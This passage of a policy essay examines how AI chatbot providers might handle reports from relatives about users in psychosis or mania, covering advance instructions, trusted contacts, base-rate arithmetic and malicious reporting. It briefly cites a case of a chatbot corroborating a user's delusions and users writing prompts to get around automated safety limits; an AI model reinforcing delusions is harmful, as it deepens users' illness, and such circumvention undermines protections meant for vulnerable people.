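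The participants were volunteers, and most had never used the kind of plan they were asked about. The survey therefore shows that many people with bipolar disorder want the option, but not how they would feel while a nurse was enforcing the plan.

Staff also have to be able to find a patient's "advance choice document" at any hour. King's College London and Thalamos' *Thalamos KCL Digital ACD Discovery Document* (2023) explored a digital version that could reach large numbers of patients. An instruction stored with a ChatGPT account would avoid part of the problem of finding it, since the provider would already have it when a relative wrote in.

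### An instruction for the model to follow

In *Delusions by design?* (2025), King's College London psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots, proposing "digital advance statements" for people with psychotic disorders. Sapatkin's *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (2025) describes what a plan might contain. The patient, ideally with a clinician, would list the themes of past delusions and early signs of relapse, and give the AI permission to "gently intervene" if these reappear. The patient could also write a message to their future self for the AI to display when they seem to be losing touch with reality.

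Such a list could give a model information that no general detection system would have. Talk of radio masts is insignificant in most conversations, but one man may have talked about them a week before each of his last three hospital admissions.

In Sapatkin's account, only the patient and the clinician write the plan. But a relative may be the first to notice a relapse, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends involving families and carers in safety planning, with guidance on early signs such as social withdrawal. The plan also depends on the model following it through weeks of conversation with someone who may argue against it. A case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, suggests that clinicians discuss a firmer plan with some patients, one that restricts their access to chatbots during acute psychosis.

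Morrin and colleagues call for urgent trials of their proposals, designed together with patients and clinicians.

### A sample instruction

The manic woman who spent her nights on ChatGPT planning a company might, once she had recovered, sit down with her psychiatrist and write something like this:

> I have bipolar disorder. This instruction starts on 1 January 2027 and ends on 31 December 2027 unless I renew it. My husband Mark and my sister Ruth may tell OpenAI if they think I am becoming manic. Nobody else can use this instruction. My warning signs are sleeping less than four hours two nights in a row, stopping my medication, and planning a business that I think will make me a billionaire. One late night doesn't count, and neither does being excited about work. If Mark or Ruth reports at least two of these signs, a reviewer may read my last seven days of conversations. If the conversations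 fit the report, ChatGPT may stop helping me with business plans and letters to investors, and may shut me out between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Please show me this message: "You wrote this when you were well. Go to bed, and ring Ruth in the morning." The limits end after 14 days. You may renew them once, if there is a new report and someone checks my conversations again. You may tell Mark and Ruth that you have received their report, but don't tell them what I wrote. Don't close my account or delete anything. If I cancel this instruction, the cancellation takes effect after seven days.

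To follow this, OpenAI's reviewers would only have to compare what Mark saw at home with what she typed. They would not have to decide whether she has capacity or make a diagnosis. She would also know where the limits came from, which may affect how she takes them. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025), a paper on mental health support from chatbots, cites studies in which users felt shocked and rejected when automated safety measures took effect, and some wrote prompts to get around them. A limit in her own words might feel less like a rejection, although nobody has tested that.

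Her list could still produce a false alarm, because a healthy woman preparing to launch a company may sleep badly and may well think it will make her rich. Her next episode might also take another form, such as a religious mission. The instruction wouldn't apply then, and OpenAI would have to treat Mark's message like any other report. If she made the list broad enough to cover every possible episode, Mark could invoke it whenever they disagreed about money.

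### If the user cancels it while ill

The hardest case is a user who tries to cancel the arrangement she made in advance. Suppose it is June, she has slept three hours since Sunday, and she has decided that Ruth, the contact she chose, is jealous of the company.

With Trusted Contact, she could act on that at once. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* says that a user can remove the contact in settings at any time, and that the contact gets a brief notification. Allowing removal at any time is reasonable for a feature that only sends alerts, and the notification may prompt a worried friend to ring. But if she could cancel her advance instruction as easily, she could do so at the very time she had meant it to apply.

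Washington State lets people who write a mental health directive choose whether they will be able to revoke it while they lack capacity. Making it irrevocable during that time respects their earlier decision, but someone must then judge whether they have lost capacity, and an AI provider's reviewers can't do that.

A fixed delay avoids the problem. Online gamblers in Great Britain can bar themselves from every licensed gambling site through a scheme called GAMSTOP. They choose a period of at least six months and cannot end it early, even if they are well and solvent by then. The delay in the sample instruction is much shorter, at seven days. It hardly affects the woman if she is well, because no limits are in force, and it gives Mark and Ruth a week to report it if she is ill.

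One objection is that she is an adult refusing something now, and nobody has shown that she can't decide for herself. She may simply have changed her mind about her sister. This would be a very strong objection to keeping her in hospital on the basis of an old document. It is weaker here because she would lose only a chatbot's help with business plans, and its company at night, for a couple of weeks. A provider can also set reasonable limits on its own service without her permission. The objection gets stronger as the restrictions become more severe, so a provider should be much less willing to enforce an old request to close an account than an old request to slow it down.

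A user's permission to share information about her should end as soon as she withdraws it, because OpenAI can lift a limit on her account the next morning but can't take back what it has already told her husband.

The delay also binds her only on the service where she had already made her plans. GAMSTOP covers a whole licensed industry, but chatbot companies have no similar scheme.

### People who never name anyone

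Most users will probably never write an instruction. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) surveyed about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities and found that between 4% and 13% had completed an advance directive, depending on the city, although most would want one if someone helped them. In *Clinician knowledge and attitudes of mental health advance statements in Victoria, Australia*, clinicians reported that a lack of time and resources limited the use of such statements. The study recommends asking everyone who enters a mental health service whether they have a statement or would like to write one.

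OpenAI does not seem to prompt every ChatGPT user about Trusted Contact. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt. A colleague who opened a new account in September 2026 saw no mention of the feature, and when she asked about it in a voice conversation, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when a user seems suicidal in a typed conversation.

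A suicidal crisis is a poor time to ask someone to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might have been among those least likely to name a contact, even though they had the most to gain from one. But people in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, many of whom had survived suicide attempts, wanted the option to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

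People with no history of psychosis have even less reason to plan for it. *The Agony of Opacity* therefore proposes inviting all users, not only patients, to describe their own signs of crisis and name close companions when they first turn to a chatbot for mental health support or philosophical discussion. The paper notes that extra steps might discourage people who value chatbots for their ease. A single optional question at sign-up would be a smaller burden, and brokers already ask customers a similar question.

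If a user has named nobody, a provider should not treat this as a refusal of outside reports. Jim had no reason to write a plan about Grok, and a message from his partner would have deserved the same attention as one from a named contact. The contact feature would do harm if support staff began using it to turn everyone else away. Once staff have read a report, they can apply limits the user has already agreed to if it came from a named contact. If it came from anyone else, the report itself has to justify any limits.

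An explicit refusal deserves more weight. A woman might instruct OpenAI to take no action on anything her former husband writes about her, and she may have good reasons. But she can't make that decision for people she might harm, so OpenAI should still look into a credible warning from him that she is about to hurt someone else.

### When the contact is the danger

Users can also choose the wrong person, or have the choice made for them. A controlling partner might make a user enter his email address. He would then learn, even from the short alert, that she has talked about suicide, and he could use that against her in a custody dispute.

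Child safety practitioners have described a similar danger in families. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbot replies to invented messages from children in trouble. Several criticised replies that sent the child straight to a parent. One said that a child may be going hungry because the parent has an addiction, and that raising it with that parent could go very badly. Another warned that in some communities a girl who tells her parents she is pregnant could be risking her life.

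When one chatbot reply advised a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another approved. Most practitioners wanted chatbots to lead children towards human help, so the objection was to assuming that a parent is safe.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before Trusted Contact existed. Cha and colleagues warn about the feature itself, writing that a guardian monitoring a user "could even be the perpetrator of harm". This warning applies more strongly to OpenAI's parental alerts, because a teenager can't choose a different parent the way an adult can choose a friend as a contact.

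Removing a contact is risky too. OpenAI notifies the person removed, so a woman who takes her husband off her account may have to explain herself to him. OpenAI tells contacts that a removal can have several reasons, including their own ineligibility, but a suspicious husband may not believe it. It would be safer to let users stop the alerts without telling the contact. Some contacts would then wrongly assume that no alerts meant the user was well, but that seems a smaller harm.

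Under FINRA's rules, a firm that delays a payment because it suspects financial exploitation normally has to notify the customer's trusted contact, but not if it reasonably believes that the contact is involved. OpenAI's reviewers could apply a similar exception before each alert. If a user has written that she wants to die because of what her husband does to her, and he is her contact, the alert should not go to him.

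## How much a report proves

A well-meaning contact can still be wrong. If Mark reports that his wife is becoming manic, she may just be tired and ambitious. How much weight his report deserves depends partly on how well relatives recognize mania, and even more on how rare mania is among ChatGPT users.

### How closely relatives and patients agree

Researchers usually study relatives' judgement by giving the same questionnaire to a person and to someone who knows them well, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about who has more problems and who has fewer, while 0 would mean that one person's answers give no clue to the other's.

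Thomas Achenbach and colleagues (2005) gathered such correlations from 108 articles about adults. The average was 0.68 for drug and alcohol use, but 0.43 for anxiety, low mood and similar problems, and 0.44 for aggression and rule-breaking. These averages may not hold everywhere, since *The Application of the Adult Self-Report and the Adult Behavior Checklist Form* reports closer agreement among Chinese adults than earlier reviews had found.

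Agreement also varies with the symptom. *Facilitating clinical application of a dimensional model for personality disorders* compares 47 patients' ratings of their own problems with ratings by people who knew them. The correlation was 0.41 for overall functioning, 0.72 for emotional lability (fast, intense changes of mood) and 0.36 for anxiousness.

If the patients were divided into a more troubled half and a less troubled half, a patient and a relative would put the patient in the same half about 63% of the time at a correlation of 0.41, and about 76% of the time at 0.72. Chance agreement would be 50%. Relatives did about as well as professionals on this measure, since patients' overall self-ratings correlated at only 0.45 with a clinician's interview (among 34 patients).

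Research on children also finds low agreement between informants about symptoms. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* cites a meta-analysis of 341 studies in which the average correlation between informants was 0.28, with better agreement on behaviour that is easy to observe. A relative is therefore more likely to notice mood swings than worry, which can stay hidden for years.

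A relative's claims also tend to be consistent with each other whether or not they are true. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* describes a study of couples in which the man had been violent. The men's ratings of their own psychopathic traits predicted how much violence they admitted, but not how much their partners reported. So if a woman writes that her brother is deluded, sleepless and dangerous, her three claims are not independent evidence, because if she has misjudged him on one point, she may well have misjudged him on the others.

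### When the patient can't see the illness

A correlation can't show who is right when two people disagree. In mania, the relative is often right, because the illness damages the patient's ability to recognise it. *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* found that patients with more severe manic symptoms had less insight. A woman who insists that she has never felt better may be describing her mood accurately and still be very ill.

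Relatives can fill some of this gap. In *Involving relatives in relapse prevention for bipolar disorder*, an interview study, one patient called their memory of past events "pretty patchy" and relied on a relative to answer questions about those events. A care coordinator guessed that planning for a relapse might lose 30% of its value if relatives were left out.

Sleep is one of the more useful things a relative can observe. *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder*, a systematic review, cites a study in which patients slept less before a shift towards mania the next day. But no single sign is reliable. In another study in the review, only 17% of patients had needed less sleep before a manic episode, and 21% had had more energy.

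A relative's experience of earlier episodes also seems to matter. In *Perception of risk of relapse among patients*, some people with schizophrenia could not name any warning signs of their first relapse. The first episode had confused and overwhelmed their families, but after a relapse the families recognised the signs faster and more accurately. Jim's family had no earlier episode to compare his behaviour with, which may be partly why they didn't suspect the laptop. A report deserves more weight from a sister who can write "this is how it started in 2023" than from one who has never seen her brother ill.

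Some patients learn to recognize their own warning signs. One man interviewed for *Qualitative investigation of targets for and barriers to interventions* had struggled to connect the changes he noticed with his illness, but hoped that hindsight would help him next time. Another, who had heard voices for decades, noticed nothing before the voices got worse.

These interviews show that relatives can notice what patients miss. They don't measure how often relatives raise false alarms, because the researchers spoke only to families of people who had the illness. A mother who mistook her son's religious conversion for psychosis would not be in the sample. Systems that take reports from worried people and record what happened next can provide evidence about false alarms.

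### Families' calls in English hospitals

Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13. Martha's Rule, which the NHS introduced in response, lets patients, relatives and staff in English hospitals call for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is listening. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July.

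NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the calls made up to that month. Of 13,481 calls, 72% came from relatives and carers. Hospitals classed 4,336 calls, or 32%, as concerning acute deterioration, meaning the patient really was getting worse quickly. In 574 of these cases, the patient moved to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care. Another 1,930 led to other changes in treatment, such as antibiotics, oxygen or a scan. The remaining 1,832 ended with advice and no change in treatment.

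Staff were right about deterioration in 60% of their calls, relatives in 29% and patients themselves in 20%.

Whether 29% is a good result depends on which calls count as correct. Another 3,340 calls did not concern acute deterioration but still raised a clinical problem, such as a late medicine or a delayed test. With those included, 57% of all calls identified something medically wrong. A report about an AI user could similarly be useful even if it misidentifies the problem. A father might write that his daughter is psychotic when she is suicidal, and a reviewer who tested only his diagnosis would miss the emergency.

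The calls also identified patients whom routine monitoring had missed. Nurses combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high score triggers a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 81% of these cases the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those patients went on to a higher level of care or a change in treatment. This is the best available evidence that people who know a patient can add something to automatic monitoring. But the figures include calls from staff, and some treatments might have changed at the next ward round anyway. NHS England advises caution and did not design the data to compare warning systems.

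An AI provider should expect a much lower share of its reports to be right than a hospital does under Martha's Rule, where both the patients and the callers are selected groups. The patients are already ill enough to be in hospital, and a relative who calls has usually sat with the patient and raised the worry with staff first. Someone who fills in a provider's web form might live 500 miles away and not have seen the user for months.

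The number of calls is no better a guide. Hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026, against roughly 1.5 million admissions a month nationally, or fewer than one call per thousand admissions. But calling a hospital team to the bedside takes more courage than sending a message. The figures also don't show how many deteriorating patients had relatives who never called.

### Reports about drivers in Missouri

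Missouri's system seems far more accurate at first sight. A 1998 law lets relatives, doctors, police officers and others report a driver who may be medically unfit. In *Medical Fitness to Drive and a Voluntary State Reporting Law*, Meuser, Carr and colleagues (2008) examined the files of 4,100 drivers aged 50 or over who were reported between 2001 and 2005. Police officers made 30% of the reports, licence office staff 27%, physicians 20% and family members 16%. Only 144 drivers, or 3.5%, kept a valid licence.

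The state never tested most of the reported drivers, so the 96.5% figure doesn't show how often the reports were right. Drivers had 30 days to see a physician and send in a form, and those who missed the deadline automatically lost their licences. Half the drivers never had the medical evaluation, and only 562 (14%) took a road test.

The physicians' opinions show even more clearly that losing a licence does not prove a driver is unfit. Physicians completed forms for 1,881 drivers. They judged 620 capable of driving safely and 853 not, and gave no opinion on the rest. Only 44 of the 620 kept their licences.

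Some of those 620 did fail the road test, as did all but 24 of the 562 people who took it, and some of those 24 needed several attempts. But the state gave the same test to teenagers, and the average reported driver was 80. Nobody tested unreported 80-year-olds for comparison, so we can't tell how much worse the reported drivers were.

The crash records are better evidence, because they did not come from the reporters. Of the drivers whom relatives reported, 43% had been in at least one crash since 1993, compared with 27% of unreported drivers matched by age and sex. The figure was 72% for drivers whom the police reported, but officers usually wrote in after a crash or a traffic violation. The records do not show who was at fault, and a crash may have prompted a relative to write. Still, they suggest that relatives were not picking drivers at random.

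Licensing officials often decided without this evidence. The highway patrol held the crash database, and more than half of the licensing files contained no crash information. Meuser and colleagues recommended linking the database to the files. OpenAI would make the same mistake if its support staff decided what to do about a user without looking at the conversations it already stores.

The law stopped people driving, and 98% of the reported drivers' crashes happened before the state acted. But taking licences away from any large group of 80-year-olds would also prevent crashes. *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians* describes mixed evidence on whether physicians' reports make roads safer, and a common worry that safe drivers lose their licences because of them.

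The main difference between Missouri and the English hospitals is that a clinical team looked at the patient after each hospital call, while a Missouri driver could lose a licence by missing a deadline. Missouri's reporters were probably not three times as accurate as the families in the English hospitals. If OpenAI suspended every reported user who failed to send a doctor's letter, almost every report would soon look correct in its records.

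Most of the Missouri drivers also had lasting conditions. Dementia or cognitive impairment appeared in 45% of the files, and psychosis in about 2% (99 of 4,100). A report of dementia will probably still be true a month later, but a report of mania may be out of date within weeks.

### How many reports would be right

The *positive predictive value* of a report is the chance that it is right, or equivalently the share of such reports that turn out to be right. Nobody has published this figure for reports about AI users, but some assumed numbers give an idea of the problem:

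- **Prevalence.** In a given week, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. They are called "ill" below for short, although signs are not a diagnosis.
- **Reports.** A report is 200 times likelier for an ill user than for anyone else. For example, someone might report 1 in 100 ill users and 1 in 20,000 of the rest.
- **Malicious reports.** People who want to harm or control a user might double the number of reports about users who are well.
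- **The check.** A check of the user's conversations flags 70% of ill users and 2% of the others.

Only the prevalence has any data behind it. The other numbers are guesses, and fairly generous ones. Among 10 million users, 7,000 would be ill, and a week's reports would look like this:

| | Sincere reports only | With malicious reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about ill users | 70 | 70 |
| Reports about other users | 500 | 1,000 |
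| **Share of reports that are right** | **12%** | **6.5%** |
| Ill users whom the check also flags | 49 | 49 |
| Other users whom the check also flags | 10 | 20 |
| **Share that are right after the check** | **83%** | **71%** |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a random user is ill are 0.0007 to 0.9993. Multiplying by 200 for the report gives odds of about 0.14 to 1, or a probability of 12%. The check is 35 times more likely to flag an ill user than one who isn't ill (70% divided by 2%), so a flag raises the odds to about 4.9 to 1, or 83%.

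A report can be strong evidence of illness even when most reports are wrong. In this example, a report raises the probability that a user is ill about 175-fold, from 0.07% to 12%. But well users outnumber ill ones by more than 1,400 to 1, so even a very small rate of mistaken reports produces more false reports than true ones. A provider that restricted accounts on reports alone would restrict seven well users for every ill one, or 14 if malicious reports doubled the number of false ones.

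The check would do even worse without the reports. If OpenAI ran it on all 10 million users, it would correctly flag 4,900 and wrongly flag about 200,000, so only 2.4% of its flags would be correct. In practice, a provider would set a stricter threshold and miss more people. The main argument for accepting reports is that two weak signals from different sources can combine into a fairly strong one.

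These percentages depend heavily on the ratio of 200, which could easily be wrong. Many relatives dislike chatbots, and some will report a teenager's harmless enthusiasm or a husband's neglect of housework. If a report were only 20 times likelier for an ill user, 1.4% of reports would be right, and 33% after the check. If it were 1,000 times likelier, the figures would be 41% and 96%.

The prevalence also depends on whom the report is about. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has a 5% chance of being manic in any week, and her husband is only 20 times more likely to report her when she is manic than when she isn't. His reports would then be right about half the time, even before anyone checked her conversations. This gives a provider a statistical reason, as well as a moral one, to treat a message sent under an advance instruction differently from one sent without it.

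Finding nothing in the conversation doesn't prove a report wrong, either. In the version without malicious reports, the check finds nothing for 511 of the 570 reported users, and 21 of those 511 are ill. That is only 4%, but nearly 60 times the rate among users in general.

### When the conversations confirm too much

The reviewer can multiply the odds to get from 12% to 83% only under an independence assumption. Among well users, the check must wrongly flag those who were reported no more often than those who weren't, and among ill users, it must detect illness just as often in both groups.

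The assumption will sometimes fail because the same innocent behaviour can cause both the report and the flag. A novelist who spends her nights writing in the voice of a paranoid narrator may worry her flatmate and also cause the check to flag her. If the check wrongly flagged 10% of reported users who were well, instead of 2%, only about half of the flagged reports would be right, or a third if malicious reports were included.

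A relative's concern may also have come from the conversations. If a brother reports his sister after finding a strange chat on her laptop, a reviewer who reads that chat is looking at the same evidence he saw. Evidence he could not have read in the chat confirms his report more strongly. For example, he might write that she has been awake since Tuesday, and the times of her messages might fit that.

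Abuse can produce what looks like evidence for the abuser's report. A frightened woman may tell ChatGPT that she can't sleep and that her husband is watching her, and a careless reviewer could take this as proof of his claim that she is paranoid. A husband who knows her password could also type alarming messages from her account.

Reports from two relatives are not always independent. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a study of children with fused forearm bones, found that parents and children agreed very closely about the children's symptoms (a correlation of 0.80). It cautions that the same family circumstances could influence both reports, so agreement does not show that either is accurate. If Mark and Ruth talked on the phone before they each wrote to OpenAI, their messages are closer to one report than to two.

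For ill users, the assumption could be wrong in either direction. If relatives mostly report people whose illness is obvious everywhere, the check would catch more than 70% of them. If relatives mostly report people who behave strangely at home but type nothing unusual, it would catch fewer.

The prevalence figure has a related weakness, because OpenAI estimated it from signs in conversations and so left out ill users who show none. If a wife reported that her husband was ill and he was one of these users, her report would count as mistaken in the table even if he were in hospital the next day. If the true prevalence were twice OpenAI's estimate, 22% of reports would be right instead of 12%.

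Because of these problems, the best corroboration is specific to the claims in the report. A general alarm for "signs of mania" does little to show whether a particular report is true. A reviewer learns more by looking for evidence of each claim that the reporter did not supply. According to Doe, OpenAI already had such evidence, because the man himself had sent the company a link to one of his reports about her.

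### A closer look and its cost

A 12% chance that someone is psychotic or manic warrants a closer look, but it is far too low to justify closing their account. A report alone can therefore rarely justify a restriction. The exceptions would be restrictions that the user asked for in advance, and perhaps a brief pause while a reviewer checks a specific threat to someone's life. Even after the closer look, between one in six and nearly one in three of the flagged users would be well. Making the model more careful with them for a few days would do little harm, but permanently deleting their conversations could do a lot.

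A privacy advocate would answer that reading the conversations is itself an intrusion. On the same assumptions, a provider with 800 million users would receive about 45,600 sincere reports a week, and 40,000 of them would be about people who were well. If a reviewer opened the conversations every time, a stranger would read what those 40,000 people had told a chatbot about their marriages, their health or their sex lives, just because someone had reported them. Most would never find out. Others might stop confiding in the model once they knew that an angry ex-husband could trigger a review.

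This intrusion is serious, and every malicious report adds to it. The provider can reduce it by having software scan the conversations first. OpenAI already scans conversations automatically, so one more scan intrudes little compared with a human reader. With the assumed check, reviewers would open the conversations of about 800 well users a week instead of 40,000. But they would also miss about 1,700 of the 5,600 ill users whom someone had reported.

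A reviewer can also check when messages were sent before reading them. If a mother reports that her son has not slept for two nights, the times of his messages may support or contradict her report without revealing what he wrote. The times can mislead, since a nurse working night shifts would show much the same pattern, but they help the reviewer decide whether to read the messages.

The wording of the report should limit which of the user's messages a reviewer reads. "He's gone mad" gives the reviewer almost nothing to test, and so almost no reason to read any of them. If the report says "He has been awake since Tuesday and thinks the neighbours are poisoning his water", a few days of messages might confirm it, but the reviewer has no reason to read what he wrote about his divorce last spring.

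## False and malicious reports

If reviewers may read only what a report gives them reason to check, users are protected from vague complaints but not from detailed lies. A man could invent a report that his ex-wife has been awake since Tuesday and thinks the neighbours are poisoning her water, and a reviewer would have grounds to open several days of her conversations.

Some false reports are honest mistakes, such as when a father mistakes his son's screenplay for a real plan. Others are *malicious*, meaning that the reporter wants to harm, control or discredit the user, whether or not parts of the report are true. The two need different defences, because a form with clear questions helps the father describe what he saw but also shows a liar what to write.

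### What a malicious reporter could gain

A controlling partner may want to cut a woman off from something she confides in, or to convince other people that she is unstable. Training slides from the US National Center on Domestic Violence, Trauma, and Mental Health (NCDVTMH, 2023) describe abusers who discredit a partner to people who might protect her, put her custody of children at risk, and exploit her mental health for money.

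Someone fighting a custody case could use even a routine reply to a report. OpenAI answered Doe's report within a day, calling it "extremely serious and troubling". If her former boyfriend had received the same reply to a report about her, he could have shown it to her family or a judge as though the company agreed with him. When a provider acknowledges a report, it should state plainly that nobody has assessed the claim yet.

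Parents who reject an adult child's religion, partner or gender transition might want the model to stop discussing it, and some would sincerely believe their child was ill. A stalker might only want to find out whether his target has an account, or to make her feel watched. An organised group could send hundreds of reports about a journalist in the hope of triggering an automatic suspension.

The aims of people who make false reports all depend on the provider doing something, such as replying, restricting the account, contacting the user or creating a file that a court might later demand. The provider therefore controls much of what they can gain from a false report.

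### Partners who threaten to report

*Mental health coercion* is the use of a partner's mental health, or of claims about it, to control them. The best figures come from a survey of callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline, which Carole Warshaw, the director of NCDVTMH, and colleagues published in 2014. Hussain and Warshaw (2017), in *Opioids, Domestic Violence, and Mental Health*, summarise the answers of 2,741 women who had experienced domestic violence and were not in immediate crisis:

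- 85.6% said that a partner or former partner had called them "crazy" or accused them of being so.
- 73.8% said that he or she had deliberately done things to make them feel they were losing their mind.
- 50.2% said that he or she had threatened to report to the authorities that they were "crazy", to keep them from getting something such as custody, medication or a protective order.
- 53.5% had sought professional help in the last few years for feeling upset or depressed. Of these, 49.8% said that a partner or former partner had tried to stop them getting that help or taking prescribed medication.

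In a companion survey of 3,248 women, 37.5% said that a partner or former partner had threatened to report their drinking or drug use.

The women were volunteers who had called a domestic violence hotline, so the percentages don't apply to couples in general. They also don't show what share of a provider's reports would be malicious, and the question was about threats rather than actual reports. But about half of a large group of abused women had a partner who already used reporting as leverage. A provider's form would give such a partner one more place to threaten to report her.

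The threat can work even if he never fills in the form, because she may not know what would happen if he did. A provider could weaken the threat by publishing a clear rule that it does not close accounts on a reporter's word alone.

### A channel open to both sides

The man in *Doe v. OpenAI* could have reported Doe through the same two email addresses she used to report him. According to Edelson PC, he had ChatGPT write a document called "Pathology by Projection: The Diagnostic Misuse Report", which described Doe's efforts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Other documents portrayed her as unstable and in need of intervention. Some listed their citation style as "Symbolic + Clinical APA hybrid (pending)", a nonexistent style named partly after the American Psychological Association.

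If Doe had a ChatGPT account, he could have attached these documents to a report about her. A reviewer would then have seen two former partners accusing each other, she in an ordinary email and he in documents with headings, scores and clinical vocabulary.

He had already sent the company a link to one of these documents, and the reviewer could have settled much of this by finding it. But a rule that favoured whoever wrote first would be dangerous, because an abuser who expects to be reported can file first and make the victim's report look like retaliation. Reviewers should read two opposing reports together and give no weight to which arrived first.

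### Reddit's suicide flag

In March 2020 the discussion site Reddit introduced a tool for users worried about someone's comments. When a user flagged a comment as a sign of self-harm, Reddit sent the commenter a private message that began by saying "a concerned redditor" had been in touch, and gave the number of a crisis line. The Daily Dot (2020) reported that Reddit had limited these messages so that a person in crisis would not get several in a row.

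Know Your Meme's *Reddit Cares Abuse* traces complaints about misuse to early 2022, when people were flagging opponents in arguments about K-pop. One user said the Reddit Cares message worked as an edgier way of telling someone to kill themselves, disguised as concern. A much larger wave followed in May 2024. Some people received the message immediately after posting harmless comments, including one about how cute thresher sharks are, and users suspected someone had written a bot.

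Reddit let recipients reply "STOP" to get no more messages, or use a link to report the message as abuse. It is unclear whether it added these options because of the taunts. According to Know Your Meme, Reddit's automated reply to an abuse report should identify the account that sent the flag, so the recipient can report that account too. Someone who honestly flagged a suicidal friend could therefore lose their anonymity if the friend was annoyed and reported the message.

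The original limit on repeat messages did little against the taunts, because one message is enough to insult somebody. Reddit's main mistake was letting a stranger trigger the message without anyone checking the comment first. An AI provider would make the same mistake if its model opened a user's next conversation with a crisis line whenever someone reported them.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, had a different problem with Samaritans Radar, its free Twitter plug-in. The plug-in scanned tweets from the accounts each subscriber followed, looking for phrases that suggested someone was struggling to cope. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber the tweet with advice on how to offer support.

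Samaritans launched its Radar app on 29 October 2014, suspended it nine days later and closed it permanently in March 2015. Nobody had told the people it monitored or asked for their consent. Twitter users with mental health problems warned that they and others would censor themselves and lose a place where they found support. Critics also feared that bullies would use the alerts, and BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reported similar worries about stalkers. Samaritans apologised and deleted the data.

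TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* blames the trouble on an assumption that people who follow you have your best interests at heart. Radar's alerts would have told a stalker when his target was at her weakest. This was a fear about what the app made possible, and the app didn't run long enough, at nine days, to show how often it would have happened.

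Radar's failure is not a reason to refuse reports, because a reporting channel brings information to the provider rather than sending it out to followers, as Radar did. But it is a strong reason not to tell reporters the outcome. A provider that answered "we checked, and we share your concern" would be alerting someone about the user, as Radar did, but based on private conversations, which are far more revealing than public tweets.

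### Court petitions to remove guns

In 22 US states, according to Everytown's *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, people can ask a court to temporarily take guns away from someone dangerous. The court's order is usually called an *extreme risk protection order*. In most of these states, a judge first decides whether to issue a short emergency order, often without hearing from the gun owner, and then holds a hearing on an order that can last about a year.

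*Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020. Partners filed 7% of them and other immediate family 2%, but two of the six states accepted petitions only from the authorities. In the four states that let relatives file, partners and immediate family filed 601 of 2,821 petitions (21%). In Maryland, where anyone eligible could file at any hour, they filed 39%.

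Judges denied or dismissed 16% of the petitions that reached a final hearing. At the emergency stage, they turned down 27% in Maryland but only about 2% in Florida, where every petitioner was a police officer. The states' laws also differ in other ways, so weaker petitions from relatives may explain only part of the gap.

In *Colorado’s first year of extreme risk protection orders*, Barnard, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) analysed 86 petitions from 2020 and found that 85% of those from police led to a year-long order, compared with 15% of those from family or household members. The counts imply that only 5 of about 34 family or household members succeeded. April Zeoli and colleagues studied 93 petitions in Oregon and also found that judges were more likely to grant those from police.

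A refusal doesn't prove that a petition was false. Some Colorado petitioners had filed in the wrong county, left out any information about guns, or named someone whom another law already barred from having guns. Police officers know how to assemble evidence, and many relatives leave that work to them. In *Extreme risk protection orders in King County, Washington*, relatives or partners filed only two of the 75 petitions, but about half of the petitions began with a call to the police from the person's family or friends.

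Before Colorado's law took effect, many people feared that liars would exploit it, and 37 of the state's 64 counties declared that they would not enforce it. The study found misuse in four of the 86 cases, or about 5%, and judges refused all four. In one, a prisoner filed against his guards. In another, someone who had apparently misunderstood the law filed against a neighbour. In a third, a petitioner with signs of mental illness claimed to live with an entire police department.

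The fourth petitioner was Susan Holmes. A campus police officer had shot and killed her son Jeremy in 2017, and she ticked a box on the form saying that she and the officer had a child in common. A judge refused her petition on 16 January 2020, according to *Attorney General Phil Weiser says judge properly ruled* (2020) from the Colorado Attorney General's Office. A jury later convicted her of perjury and attempting to influence a public servant (CBS News, *Susan Holmes, Fort Collins Mother, Convicted Of Lying On Red Flag Petition*), and a judge sentenced her to two years' supervised probation. The Denver newspaper Westword called the prosecution extraordinary.

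These figures probably understate dishonesty, since the Colorado researchers counted misuse only when a petitioner lied about the relationship, and malice only when it led to a perjury charge. A petitioner who truthfully said she was the gun owner's wife but invented his threats would not appear in either count unless she was charged with perjury.

Even so, misuse seems to have been much less of a problem in Colorado's courts than on Reddit. A Colorado petitioner had to file in person, give evidence and convince a judge, while a Reddit user could send an insult with a few clicks. A provider's web form will be nearly as easy to use as Reddit's flag, so the provider will have to protect users mainly by checking reports before acting on them.

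### Verified identity

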